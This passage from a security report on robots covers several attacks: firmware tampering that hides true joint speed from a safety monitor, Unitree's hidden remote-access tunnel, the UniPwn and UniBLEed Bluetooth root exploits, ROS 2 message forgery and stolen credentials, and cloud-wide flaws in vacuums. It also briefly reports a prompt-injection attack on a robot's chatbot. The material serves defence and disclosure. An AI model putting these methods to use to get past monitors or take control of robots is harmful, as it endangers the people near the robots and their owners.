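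| Observer | Speed (radians per second) | Turn after 1.25 seconds | Apparent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, from joint readings | 0.2 | 14° | Normal, until a camera image shows the arm 29° too far |
| Monitor | 0.2 | 14° | Within the limit of 0.3 |
| Operator's screen | 0.2 | 14° | Normal |
| Operator watching the arm | No exact figure | About 43° | Too fast, if the operator knows the intended speed |
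| Actual joint | 0.6 | 43° | Twice the limit |

The effect depends on how the policy responds to the camera. Suppose it ignores the false joint angle and requests exactly the movement needed to remove the error in the camera image. If the error is e and the firmware multiplies movements by k, the joint moves by ke and the new error is (1 − k)e. When k is 3, the new error is −2e, so each correction doubles the error and swings the arm to the other side of the target. When k is 1.5, each correction halves the error, so the policy compensates for the tampering and a test that checks only the arm's final position could miss it.

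With k at 3, the policy's second request would be 0.4 radians per second in the opposite direction. This exceeds the monitor's limit and triggers a stop command, but the altered firmware can ignore it. A real policy would also receive the false joint angle, which conflicts with the image, so its response is harder to predict. Only a measurement that bypasses the altered firmware, such as a camera image or a separate joint sensor, can show the true movement.

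Quarta and colleagues demonstrated similar effects separately, with the false display and the 2-millimetre deviation. They didn't combine the two in one attack.

### What an inspection of the Unitree G1 established

Finding such a change requires access to the firmware, which manufacturers often protect. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1 and analysed its stored software. Two layers of encryption protect the configuration files for the program that starts and supervises the robot's other services. The outer layer uses the same key on every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered it. The inner layer depends on the individual robot's hardware, and it withstood more than 500 attempted transformations. The shared key is a weakness, but recovering it was not enough to read the files or replace the firmware.

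Mayoral-Vilches rates the G1's security B+ and says its architecture is probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot. The accompanying comparison lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the shared key.

The evidence about updates is weaker. One table lists the G1's update packages as unverified, but an AI agent running on the robot made that assessment, and Mayoral-Vilches describes no test with a false update. The later database entry on Unitree's updates covers several models, which makes the claim more plausible.

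The inspection also found that the robot sends status reports to the manufacturer's servers every 300 seconds, including its battery condition, joint positions and running programs. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the owner and no way to opt out, and describes the G1 as a surveillance platform. The recorded traffic supports a narrower conclusion, because the robot sent only 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes. That is an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second, far too little for continuous video. The report's own figure of 1.03 megabits per second is about 400 times higher and cannot be the average for that period. *Cybersecurity AI*, a companion paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), acknowledges that their limited inspection did not confirm surveillance through the robot's microphones and cameras.

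### Remote access installed by the manufacturer

Sometimes the genuine firmware includes the unwanted access. All three versions of the Unitree Go1, a robot dog costing from $2,500 to $8,500, had the same remote-access service, according to CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1*. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers, reports that the service started with the robot and used CloudSail, a commercial product for reaching devices behind firewalls. Anyone with a valid key could take complete control of the robot and reach other devices on its network. The documentation did not mention the service, and Unitree gave owners no choice about it.

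Unitree received a public warning about a suspected backdoor in December 2023. It revoked the known key in March 2025, two days after the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published their findings. But the program remained on the robots, and AHA! warns that a new key would make them accessible again. The program survived restarts and could bypass a robot's learned policy, just as altered firmware can. A signature check would not have caught it, because it was part of the software Unitree shipped.

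Accounts differ on whether the tunnel in Unitree's Go1 robot was deliberate. Unitree called it a cybersecurity vulnerability in a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree says that hackers obtained the key illegally, that newer models are unaffected, and that such tunnels are a "common feature among many robots on the market". In the same article, the US lawmaker John Moolenaar calls the access intentional. The researchers' report takes no position on intent, according to ZME Science's *These Robot Dogs Kept Going Viral on Social Media*. Makris later told IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, that deliberate flaws and sloppy development would be "equally bad".

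To tell a support feature from a backdoor, it's more useful to ask what the owner knows and controls than what the developer intended, because the same code could result from a plan or from carelessness. A support feature should appear in the documentation, and the owner should be able to switch it off and approve each session. Its permissions should fit its purpose, so a technician who only needs to read fault logs shouldn't be able to move the robot's legs. It should also keep a record that the owner can read.

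The Go1 service was undocumented and started without the owner's approval, so "backdoor" is a fair description whatever Unitree intended. AHA! classifies the flaw as "hidden functionality", which also doesn't depend on motive. Unitree points out that many robots have such tunnels, which is a reason to accept remote support as normal but doesn't justify hiding it.

A disclosed support feature can still be insecure. ABB offered a remote "service box" as part of its support contracts, but Quarta and colleagues found that the box logged in to the robot's main computer with a fixed password that customers could not change. ABB later fixed the flaw. When a feature is disclosed, the owner at least knows there is a connection to secure or unplug.

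Remote updates make the distinction harder to draw. A manufacturer that can install any signed update can also add a new remote-access program or restore one that the owner removed. The signature shows only that the manufacturer approved the code. Refusing all updates would also block security fixes, so owners have to trust the manufacturer to some extent. They can have more control if the robot shows which version it is running and lets them decide when to install the next one.

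## Takeover through Bluetooth and wireless setup

The remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 needed an internet connection. A new robot gets its connection when the owner sends it a Wi-Fi password, and the robot has to accept that password before it has a trusted link to anyone. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published two attacks on this step, UniPwn and UniBLEed, which gave them root access to Unitree robots from Bluetooth range. An attacker with root access can bypass or replace the learned policy.

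### Why the first connection is exposed

Most robots have no keyboard for typing a Wi-Fi password, so many use Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) for setup, as IEEE Spectrum explains. The owner's phone finds the robot by radio and sends it the network's name and password. The robot stores them, restarts its Wi-Fi and joins the network. When setup begins, the phone and the robot share no secret, so the robot can't distinguish its owner from a stranger in the next room unless the manufacturer adds some other proof. A code printed inside the box or a button that the owner has to press on the robot would help.

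The setup program often has root access because operating systems such as Linux normally let only an administrator change network settings and restart network services. The easiest solution is to run the whole program, or the script it calls, as root. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) reports that Unitree's restart script runs as root. One of the first programs a stranger can reach is therefore also one of the most powerful on the robot. In a safer design, a program with few permissions reads the messages and passes checked values to a small helper that can only change the Wi-Fi settings.

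### Pairing, encryption, authentication and ownership

In Bluetooth pairing, two devices agree on secret keys for the link between them. Any device in range can complete the simplest form of pairing. Encryption adds little protection if every robot has the same key and someone extracts it. Authentication identifies the sender but doesn't show that the sender owns the robot. Requiring proof of ownership is a form of authorisation.

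A neighbour who owns the same model of robot could use their own phone to pair with the robot next door, encrypt the messages and log in to the manufacturer's service with a genuine account. Only a check that the neighbour owns that particular robot would keep them out.

Published accounts don't always distinguish these terms. AHA! describes UniPwn as starting with pairing, which seems to mean using the robot's built-in key. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) describes the same attack as working without pairing.

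### UniPwn: the same key on every robot

Andreas Makris, one of the researchers who exposed the Go1 tunnel, found the flaw in April 2025. *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes three weaknesses that an attacker can combine. First, the robots encrypt their setup messages with a built-in key that is identical on all of them, so someone who extracts it from one robot can write messages that the others will accept. The identity check that follows requires only a fixed word, which is also the same on every robot. AHA! concludes that there is effectively no authentication.

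The third weakness is that the robot's setup program copies the network name and password into an operating system command without checking them. An attacker can therefore send a password that contains another command, and the operating system will run it as root, an attack called command injection.

A simple demonstration of the attack reboots the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also hide a program in the startup routine to send out data and block new firmware.

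UniPwn affected Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. AHA! lists tests on Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8 and G1 firmware up to 1.4.4. The attack works on both types of robot because, according to NVD (2025), all Unitree models use firmware derived from one codebase.

The official severity scores understate the risk of the flaws in combination. BeyondMachines lists four entries for UniPwn, with scores from 4.7 to 8.2 out of 10. The two lowest scores belong to the fixed word and the shared key, even though these let a stranger reach the more serious flaws. AHA! calls its own 7.3 rating for one of the command injections somewhat misleading, because the rating is for an attacker who has already logged in.

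UniPwn may well be the first attack to work over Bluetooth on a walking humanoid. Makris and Finisterre call it the first publicly disclosed exploit against humanoid robots, but IOActive's ransomware for NAO and Pepper preceded it by seven years.

### UniBLEed: a key for any account

Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed on August 27, 2026. He had already reported a flaw in the Go2's internal messages in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026). According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), he had spent about three months on the G1.

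The G1 accepted a first Bluetooth message from any device, without pairing. It could then send out its secret key, encrypted so that only Unitree's cloud service could read it. This part of the design is defensible, because a stranger who obtained the encrypted key couldn't use it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) also confirms that the later Wi-Fi commands required an authenticated connection. During a normal setup, the owner's app forwards the encrypted key to the cloud, which decrypts it and sends it back.

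The cloud service checked that each request came from a valid Unitree account but not that the account owned the robot. Anyone with a free account could therefore get the key to a G1 within Bluetooth range.

With the key, Laflamme could send Wi-Fi settings to the robot. One flaw in the setup script let him make the robot join a network he controlled. A second flaw, a buffer overflow, gave him root access. A program on the G1 set aside a fixed amount of memory for a piece of text but didn't check the text's length, so text that was too long spilled into the memory beside it and changed which code the program ran next.

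This gave Laflamme root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. He warns that an attacker could replace the robot's AI models, tamper with its perception or disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. He bases these predictions on the access he obtained. In the notation used earlier for policy tests, such an attacker could change g, π and h together.

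INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the attack in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) as needing neither pairing nor credentials. The version Laflamme demonstrated needed a Unitree account, but this is little obstacle because accounts are free.

The flaw may not affect every G1. Laflamme's title refers to "any Unitree G1", but VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the G1 EDU, with firmware up to version 1.5.2, and Unitree treats the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models. The Hacker News found no confirmation that the flaw affects other Unitree robots, though the shared codebase makes it plausible that at least some are affected.

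### A chatbot service as the way in

Laflamme published a companion flaw on the same day, a path traversal flaw in the service that runs the G1's AI chatbot. The service accepts uploaded files as "knowledge" for the chatbot, but it hardly checked their names. An attacker could include a path in the file name to place the file in a folder whose programs another service runs as root, and then trigger that service.

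INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists two further weaknesses that the attack needs: a bridge that passes messages from outside into the robot's internal DDS traffic without authentication, and a key stored where any program on the robot can read it. Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026) notes that an attacker can get in through an Ethernet cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point.

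The flaw is in the code that saves the file, so the robot would be just as vulnerable even if the chatbot refused every harmful request. Red-teaming the chatbot with hostile prompts would not find the flaw.

Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao attacked the model itself. In a December 2025 talk at the congress of CCC, a German hackers' association, they described gaining root access to Unitree robots through prompt injection, which uses text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. A more resistant model might have stopped this attack, so tests of the chatbot's behaviour are relevant to it.

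The chatbot flaw also helped Laflamme exploit UniBLEed. Operating systems often load programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes a buffer overflow harder to exploit. According to Paganini, Laflamme used the chatbot flaw to find the address he needed. The chatbot flaw scores 8.7 out of 10, against 7.7 for the Bluetooth flaw, which VulnCheck rates as more complex to exploit.

### Whether the attacks could spread

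A flaw is wormable if a compromised device can use it to take over another device without human action. Both cases meet the basic technical condition, since the robots have Bluetooth radios and an attacker with root access can run programs on them. There is much less evidence of actual spread. Makris and Finisterre argue that an infected robot could scan for others and compromise them, but they describe no test between robots. Laflamme tested this with two G1 robots in one room.

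A simple calculation shows what else matters. Let n be the number of vulnerable robots that a compromised robot meets before someone repairs it, and p the chance that the attack succeeds on each. The average number of new victims per compromised robot is

R = n × p.

Suppose, for illustration, that n is 4 and p is 0.5, so R is 2. The first robot would compromise two others on average, those two would compromise four more, and the number of newly compromised robots would keep doubling as long as enough vulnerable robots were nearby. If the owners fixed three of every four robots, n would fall to 1 and R to 0.5. The expected total of compromised robots, including the first, would then be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

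Laflamme's test shows that p is greater than zero under favourable conditions. It does not estimate n, because there was only one other robot to attack. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats the claim that the attack could continue from robot to robot "indefinitely", which a test with two robots cannot establish.

Location probably limits n more than anything else. Humanoid Guide, citing Tech Times, gives UniPwn a range of about 30 metres and reports that universities, research institutes and individual developers bought 74% of the humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025. A laboratory with five G1s could lose all of them, but the attack would then stop unless someone carried a robot to another site or walked it there, which the attacker could do. AHA! imagines someone taking over a police robot at a siege and steering it towards others. Nottinghamshire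 Police in the UK were testing a Go2 when Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force had ignored attempts to warn it.

The two attacks would also spread differently. A robot infected through UniPwn already has the key it needs to infect the next robot, because both use the same one. UniBLEed requires a new key for each victim, and until the summer of 2026 the attacker had to request it from Unitree's cloud. Unitree could therefore interrupt the spread of UniBLEed by changing its own server, without updating any robots, but it could not do the same for UniPwn.

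No source documents a criminal attack with either method. Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* refers to "exploitation in the wild", but its only examples are demonstrations by researchers. Rescana also reports no evidence of criminal or state-backed use, and no entry in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The two-robot test that The Hacker News describes was also a demonstration, so the "active exploitation" label is wrong on the available evidence.

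### Unitree's response and the state of the fixes

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree about UniPwn on May 14, 2025. Unitree created an email address for security reports about two weeks later, but refused their offer of an in-person demonstration and their request to borrow a robot. On July 20 it replied that fixes could take "quarters or years". Makris had grown impatient and published the shared keys that month. The full attack was published on September 20. In their write-up, Makris and Finisterre complain that Unitree did not engage meaningfully. This is harsh, since their own timeline includes Unitree's replies, though none of them led to a fix.

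Publishing a working attack before a fix exists exposes owners to anyone who copies it, but keeping this one secret would have left them unaware of a weakness that Unitree might not repair for years. After publication, Unitree announced on September 29 that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. AHA! checked recent updates on October 7 and found that they did not fix the command injection.

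The 2026 disclosure went much better. Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May, and Unitree added the missing ownership check between July 1 and August 6. It also paid him $5,000, and he called the collaboration close to ideal, according to Paganini. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) puts the total at $6,700 by December. Unitree had clearly become easier to work with, but the comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because changing a cloud service is quicker than changing firmware on thousands of robots, and the firmware update came out five days after Laflamme published.

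| Flaw | Unitree's fix | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | "Majority of the fixes" announced in September 2025 | AHA! found it unfixed in October 2025 |
| UniBLEed, cloud service | Ownership check, July to August 2026 | Laflamme confirmed that it stops his original attack |
| UniBLEed, robot firmware | Version 1.5.5.0, September 1, 2026, reportedly blocks the attack | Laflamme has not checked it |
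| Chatbot service | Possibly the same firmware version | None reported |

According to The Hacker News, even after the cloud fix, an attacker can still attack a robot with old firmware by using an account linked to it or a key obtained earlier. Only the firmware update would stop a former collaborator who kept the robot's key, for example.

It is harder to establish whether UniPwn still works. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that the YouTuber Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password in May 2026. That resembles UniPwn, but the robot may have had old firmware. Humanoid Guide relays a September 2026 report that independent researchers had documented no public patch and that the authentication design was still in use. Laflamme's work suggests that Unitree made a partial change on the G1 EDU, since he probably wouldn't have needed to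 get a key from the cloud if the old shared key still worked. It doesn't show whether Unitree made the same change on the Go2, B2 or H1.

Until owners have a confirmed fix, Mayoral-Vilches advises them to disable Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. An isolated network limits what a compromised robot can reach, but it doesn't block an attack that arrives over Bluetooth. Disabling Bluetooth would block it, though he told IEEE Spectrum that owners "need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

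## Interception and forgery of messages inside the robot

An attacker who has joined a robot's network, for example over Bluetooth, may not need root access to move the robot. The programs inside many robots act on each other's messages without checking who sent them, so the attacker may only need to run another program that sends messages.

### How the programs find each other

ROS 2 calls the programs in a robot nodes. Nodes exchange continuous data, such as sensor readings, through named channels called topics. When a node publishes a message to a topic, every node that subscribes to that topic receives a copy. In a wheeled robot, for example, the policy might subscribe to a topic for camera images and publish target speeds to another topic that the motion controller subscribes to. Feng and colleagues place these topics at the boundary between the decision layer and the middleware.

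The nodes connect automatically. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Discovery*, a new node announces itself to the other nodes on the network that have the same domain number. They reply with information about themselves, and the middleware sets up the connections. Nodes repeat their announcements periodically so that nodes that start later can find them. The domain number keeps groups of nodes separate but doesn't authenticate them.

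The ROS 2 documentation's *About Topics* describes this system as "anonymous", and a topic can have any number of publishers and subscribers. Engineers can therefore replace a policy with a joystick or record the camera images without changing any other program. By default, ROS 2 enables none of the security features of DDS, as ROS 2 Design's *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* states, so an intruder can use the same flexibility to read the camera images or publish a speed from any program that can join the domain.

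The extra program may already be on the robot if several parties share the system. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, describes ways for an attacker to gain privileges or obtain information in such systems despite the separation between the parties.

### When true and forged commands compete

Suppose the policy in the wheeled robot detects a person ahead and publishes a speed of zero ten times a second. An intruder's node publishes a speed of 1 metre per second to the same topic sixty times a second. The motion controller follows the most recent message it received.

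| Time (milliseconds) | Message that arrives | Speed the controller then follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True: stop | 0 |
| 10 | Forged: 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 27, 43, 60, 77 and 93 | Forged: 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 100 | True: stop | 0 |
| 110 | Forged: 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

The controller follows the forged speed for 90 of every 100 milliseconds. The wheels can't stop and restart within the other 10, so the robot drives towards the person at about 0.9 metres per second even though the policy's output remains correct.

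If an attacker sends n evenly spaced forged messages for every true one, and n is at least 1, the true commands apply for an average of 1/(2n) of the time. That is half the time when n is 1 and about 8% when n is 6. The table shows 10% for the latter because of when the forged messages start. If the policy has finished its task and stopped publishing, a single forged command can stay in force until the controller's timeout, if it has one. A controller that rejects sudden changes of speed, or accepts commands from only one source, would behave differently.

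### Robots open to the internet

The first version of ROS was even more open. Its nodes found each other through a central directory, the ROS master, which accepted requests from anyone who connected. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) reports that ROS's designers deliberately left out security because they had no clear picture of the threats and were not security experts.

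DeMarinis and colleagues searched about 3.7 billion internet addresses for ROS masters three times between December 2017 and January 2018. They found 144, 122 and 102 masters, in 28 countries. More than 70% were at universities or research institutions. Of the 144 in the first scan, 37 were simulations, 37 had nothing running on them and 19 appeared to be robots. The researchers judged this from the topic names because connecting to a stranger's robot could have been dangerous.

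The researchers took over one robot at a US university, with its owners' consent, and could view its camera images and move it. Two of the exposed robots, a Baxter research robot and a drone, turned out to be the researchers' own, and they had not meant to put either online.

These counts are now out of date. They don't show how many ROS 2 robots are exposed, because ROS 2 has no master for a scan to find. Each scan also missed some robots, because most were online for only hours or days at a time.

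### What SROS2 adds

Secure ROS 2 (SROS2) is an extension to ROS 2 that uses the security features of DDS. The robot's owner creates a certificate authority, a pair of keys that the nodes on the robot trust. The authority signs a certificate for each node, or for a group of nodes with the same rules. The certificate links the node's name to its public key, and the node proves its identity with the matching private key. SROS2 can also encrypt the messages between nodes.

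The authority also signs a permission file for each node that lists which topics it may read and which it may publish to. A camera program can then publish images but not speeds. In the wheeled robot example, the intruder's node would have no certificate, so the other nodes would ignore it.

Owners have to turn these protections on, because the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security* says that security is off by default even when the necessary files are present. If an owner turns it on but makes a mistake in the files, the affected node still starts, without security, unless the owner has also set a second option that enforces it. In an example in the same documentation's *Setting up security*, a node with this fault starts normally but can't read another node's encrypted messages. A mistake in one node is therefore likely to be noticed, because that node stops receiving data. A mistake that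 affects every node is more dangerous, since they could all communicate without protection and the robot would seem to work.

Developers have other reasons to leave SROS2 off. Nodes that use DDS software from different vendors can't communicate securely. Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, cite studies in which developers disabled the protection because it slowed their messages.

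### Flaws in the access rules

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, looked for flaws in SROS2 itself. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, so they reduced the part that handles communication to 23 key functions and built a formal model from them. They then used a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, to find states that broke any of six security requirements. This method can find real flaws but can't rule out others.

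They assumed that a team of robots had SROS2 set up correctly and that an attacker controlled one of the robots. This is a strong assumption because the attacker already has a valid certificate, but access rules exist for this situation. They found four flaws.

| Flaw | What the malicious robot can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old permission files stay valid | Load an old file to regain access that the owner has withdrawn | Owners can revoke certificates since ROS 2 Humble (May 2022) |
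| A running node keeps its old permissions | Refuse to restart the node | The owner can make every node leave and rejoin |
| Default settings sign some data without encrypting it | Learn which robots use which topics | Patches existed in 2022, but the main version of ROS 2 did not include them |
| Permission files in official examples contain too much | Read other robots' permissions in its own file | The owner can write narrower files |

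The remedy for the first flaw is a revocation list, which names certificates that nodes should no longer accept. *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* (Cabral Berenfus, 2022) describes how owners can add one. The list is a partial fix because the owner has to replace and revoke a robot's certificate whenever its permissions change. Deng and colleagues doubt that the first two flaws can ever be fully patched, since an owner with an unreliable network can't constantly check what every robot is running.

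The attacks were first tried in simulation. In an airport, a cleaning robot kept access to the doors of every zone it had cleaned and closed them on other robots. On a campus, a robot published false positions for a second robot more often than the second robot published its true ones. The control station planned a route from the false position, and the second robot followed the route into an obstacle.

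The false positions also worked on three real Turtlebot robots in a mock warehouse. With its own obstacle avoidance off, the victim crashed into walls and other robots. With obstacle avoidance on, it stopped, because the station's commands conflicted with what it sensed. This simple local check prevented collisions but did not fix the access rules.

These attacks were hard to trace because ROS 2 messages did not name their publisher and SROS2 kept no logs. Deng and colleagues propose a scheme in which the sender signs each message and encrypts it for chosen recipients, who check the signature against a list of approved senders. The scheme stopped the first three attacks in their tests, but it can't prevent an insider from flooding the network.

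### Stolen credentials and valid forgeries

SROS2 checks whether a sender has the right credentials, so it can't distinguish a legitimate sender from an attacker who has copied them. Sakib and colleagues demonstrated this on a QCar2, a small self-driving research car that was following a route with four stop signs. They altered the software package that creates SROS2 credentials so that it still worked as usual but also sent copies of the new keys, certificates and permission files to an attacker.

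Before the theft, the attacker's computer was on the same network as the car but couldn't list any of the car's protected topics. With the stolen files it could list them all and publish to them, and the car accepted its forged messages as genuine. The attacker sent these 60 times a second, and they overrode the real ones.

A forged throttle command of zero stopped the car on a clear road, and a forged full-throttle command led to a high-speed crash. The attacker could instead forge the output of the car's vision system. A false report that a stop sign was 0.6 metres away made the car stop too early, and the car failed to stop when the report put a nearby sign at 5 metres. In the notation used earlier for policy tests, the throttle attack changes h and the stop-sign attack changes g.

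The paper describes one trial of each kind and gives no success rates. The attack also requires both a tampered package on the owner's computer and a machine on the car's private network. But the paper shows that the attack can crash the car even when encryption and authentication work as designed.

Sakib and colleagues recommend signed packages and checks that each message is physically plausible. The plausibility check would have to test more than the range of values, since a forged message that puts a stop sign 5 metres away is within a plausible range. A check on changes between messages might catch the forgery, since the true and forged messages would make the sign appear to jump back and forth.

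Recovery could also be difficult, because a thief who has the authority's private key as well as a stolen certificate can sign new certificates after the owner revokes the stolen one. The owner would then have to replace the authority and every certificate it had signed. The authority's own certificate is valid for ten years. The ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding the security keystore* warns owners to protect the private key.

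An attacker could plant a tampered package in many places. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) counted 74.7 million downloads of ROS-related Docker images (ready-made bundles of software). About 4,400 images from outside the major verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million (10.2%) of those downloads. The count shows how much third-party software people use and is not evidence that any of it is malicious. Official sources can be compromised too. Sakib and colleagues note that in 2019, attackers compromised the servers that build the official ROS packages, and the maintainers had to replace their signing key.

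### The Unitree Go2: a message that installs a program

A forged speed command loses its effect soon after the attacker stops sending it, but messages on some topics have more lasting effects. For example, Unitree's Go2 robot dog lets owners program actions and start them with a button on the handheld controller. On some firmware versions, the robot accepted these programs from a DDS topic without authentication or authorisation.

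Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found the flaw, CVE-2026-27509, two days after their robot arrived in October 2025. GCVE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026) describes how an attacker on the same network can exploit it by sending the robot a message that contains a program. The robot saves the program, links it to a controller button, and runs it as root when someone presses that button. The link survives a restart, so the program can run long after the attacker has left the network.

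The flaw scores 8.5 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0 and 8.0 on CVSS 3.1. Both scores reflect that the attacker must be on the same network and that someone must press the button. The second condition offers little protection, since people normally use the controller by pressing its buttons.

Unitree had hidden the topic in version 1.1.11 of the ordinary model, which stopped the attack there but left the vulnerable code in place. On the day they learned this, Laflamme and Peng found another way to reach that code (CVE-2026-27510). They changed the ready-made actions that Unitree's Android app stores on the phone, and got root access again.

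Unitree released version 1.1.13 on February 24, 2026 to fix the phone attack, and tightened its review of programs users share through its marketplace. The DDS flaw will probably remain in the EDU version, and Laflamme attributes this to the "nature and requirements of that offering". Researchers and teachers presumably buy that version to program it, so closing the DDS topic would remove part of what they paid for. Requiring a certificate from anyone who publishes to the topic would be a better solution.

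### Reading the messages

An intruder who only listens doesn't disturb the robot, so the owner is less likely to notice. Even partial information can reveal what a robot is doing. In a simulated clinic, Deng and colleagues used the flaw in SROS2's default settings to record every minute which map areas the other robots were using. From this they worked out that one robot was patrolling the nurses' rooms, another was guiding people between the counter and the waiting area, and a third was making deliveries.

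Full encryption hides the contents of messages but not their size, timing or destination. Deng and colleagues noticed that an eavesdropper on a ROS 2 system can therefore guess which nodes subscribe to the same topic. DDS sends each subscriber its own copy of a message, and the copies leave the same address at almost the same moment and have similar lengths.

The size and timing of encrypted messages can also reveal what a robot is doing. In *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023) recorded the encrypted traffic between a Kinova Gen3 arm and the computer that controlled it. The arm uses its own protocol instead of ROS 2, but the same principle applies. It performed each of four actions 50 times: picking up and placing an object, pouring water, turning on a switch and pressing a key. Each recording lasted 5 to 30 seconds.

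Each type of command produced a recognisable pattern in the traffic. Gripper commands produced a series of packets of just over 100 bytes in both directions, while commands to move the arm in a straight line took less time and usually got a longer reply. Tang and colleagues used signal processing to find these patterns in a recording, then trained a classifier to recognise the action from their order and timing. For example, picking up and placing an object appears as two bursts of gripper commands with movement between them. The classifier identified 97% of the actions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

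The result probably overstates what an eavesdropper could do in a home or hospital. The classifier had to choose among four actions, so it would mislabel any other action, such as folding a towel. Tang and colleagues also wrote all the scripts themselves and assume the eavesdropper owns an identical arm to practise on. However, many robots repeat a few known tasks, and recognising one in a hospital could reveal a patient's treatment or medication times.

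The same approach works when a person controls the robot remotely. *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) used packet features such as size and timing to reconstruct the movements of a small teleoperated arm and the warehouse tasks they were part of.

A robot can hide these patterns by padding every packet to the same length, or by sending packets at a constant rate and filling the gaps with dummy packets. Padding uses more bandwidth, and a constant rate can delay commands. Tang and colleagues tested both and found it hard to protect the traffic without making the network much less efficient.

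## Cloud services and control of whole fleets

An attacker needs access to a robot's own network to forge messages inside it. Many robots also exchange messages with their manufacturer's servers, and an attacker who can misuse those servers can reach robots in other cities.

### The link between a robot and its manufacturer

A home router normally blocks incoming connections from the internet but lets devices in the home connect out. A connected robot therefore opens a connection to the manufacturer's server and keeps it open, so the server can send a command at any time. Many robots do this with MQTT (Message Queuing Telemetry Transport), a messaging protocol for connected devices. MQTT uses topics, as ROS 2 does, but every message goes through a central server called a broker.

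When a robot vacuum's owner is at work and presses "clean" in an app, the app contacts the manufacturer's cloud service, which publishes a command to that vacuum's topic. The broker sends the command to the vacuum over the open connection. The vacuum sends status reports, or telemetry, back over the same connection, which can also carry notices of new firmware to the vacuum. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud that Shark's vacuums use, also keeps a "shadow" of each device, a document that stores its settings and commands.

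These links are hard to interrupt for long. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre found that Unitree's G1 humanoid connects to two MQTT servers within five seconds of starting, and reconnects within seconds if the link breaks. One of the two connections belongs to the program that handles updates. The Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower, has a mobile-network modem as well as Wi-Fi, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, so blocking it on the home router doesn't cut it off.

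### Identity and permission

The broker needs both authentication and authorisation. As in SROS2, a robot can prove its identity with a certificate and a private key, while a policy on the server lists the topics that the certificate may use. The policy should restrict each robot to its own topics, so that someone who extracts the key from a robot in their possession could control only that robot. If the policy instead allows every robot's topics, the same key gives access to the whole fleet, even though the identity check works correctly.

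A mistake in the policy also makes physical protection less useful, because an attacker can buy one robot and take it apart at home. The attacker can send commands to every robot directly, so the attack does not have to spread from robot to robot, as it would over Bluetooth.

A flaw in a cloud service can expose robots without anyone having to take one apart. Unitree's cloud service gave out a G1's secret key to any account holder. Sammy Azdoufal connected his own app to DJI's servers because he wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The servers accepted his credentials for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*. DJI fixed the flaw within weeks.

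### The Shark vacuums

A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark RV2320EDUS vacuum and extracted its certificate through a debug console. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), anyone with the certificate could read and publish to the topics of any Shark device in the same AWS region, one of the separate areas into which Amazon divides its cloud.

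The vacuums' own software made the mistake more serious. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a program on the vacuum that took short commands from its shadow document and ran them as root. An attacker with one certificate could therefore run root commands on other people's vacuums, as well as start and stop them.

tokay0 tested this only on vacuums he had bought. With the certificate from the first, he took over a second one of a different model and watched its live camera feed. CyberInsider reports that he could also control the vacuum's movement, and that the tested devices stored maps of the home and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords. An attacker would need the serial number of each target, but a certificate that can read the whole fleet's messages also reveals serial numbers.

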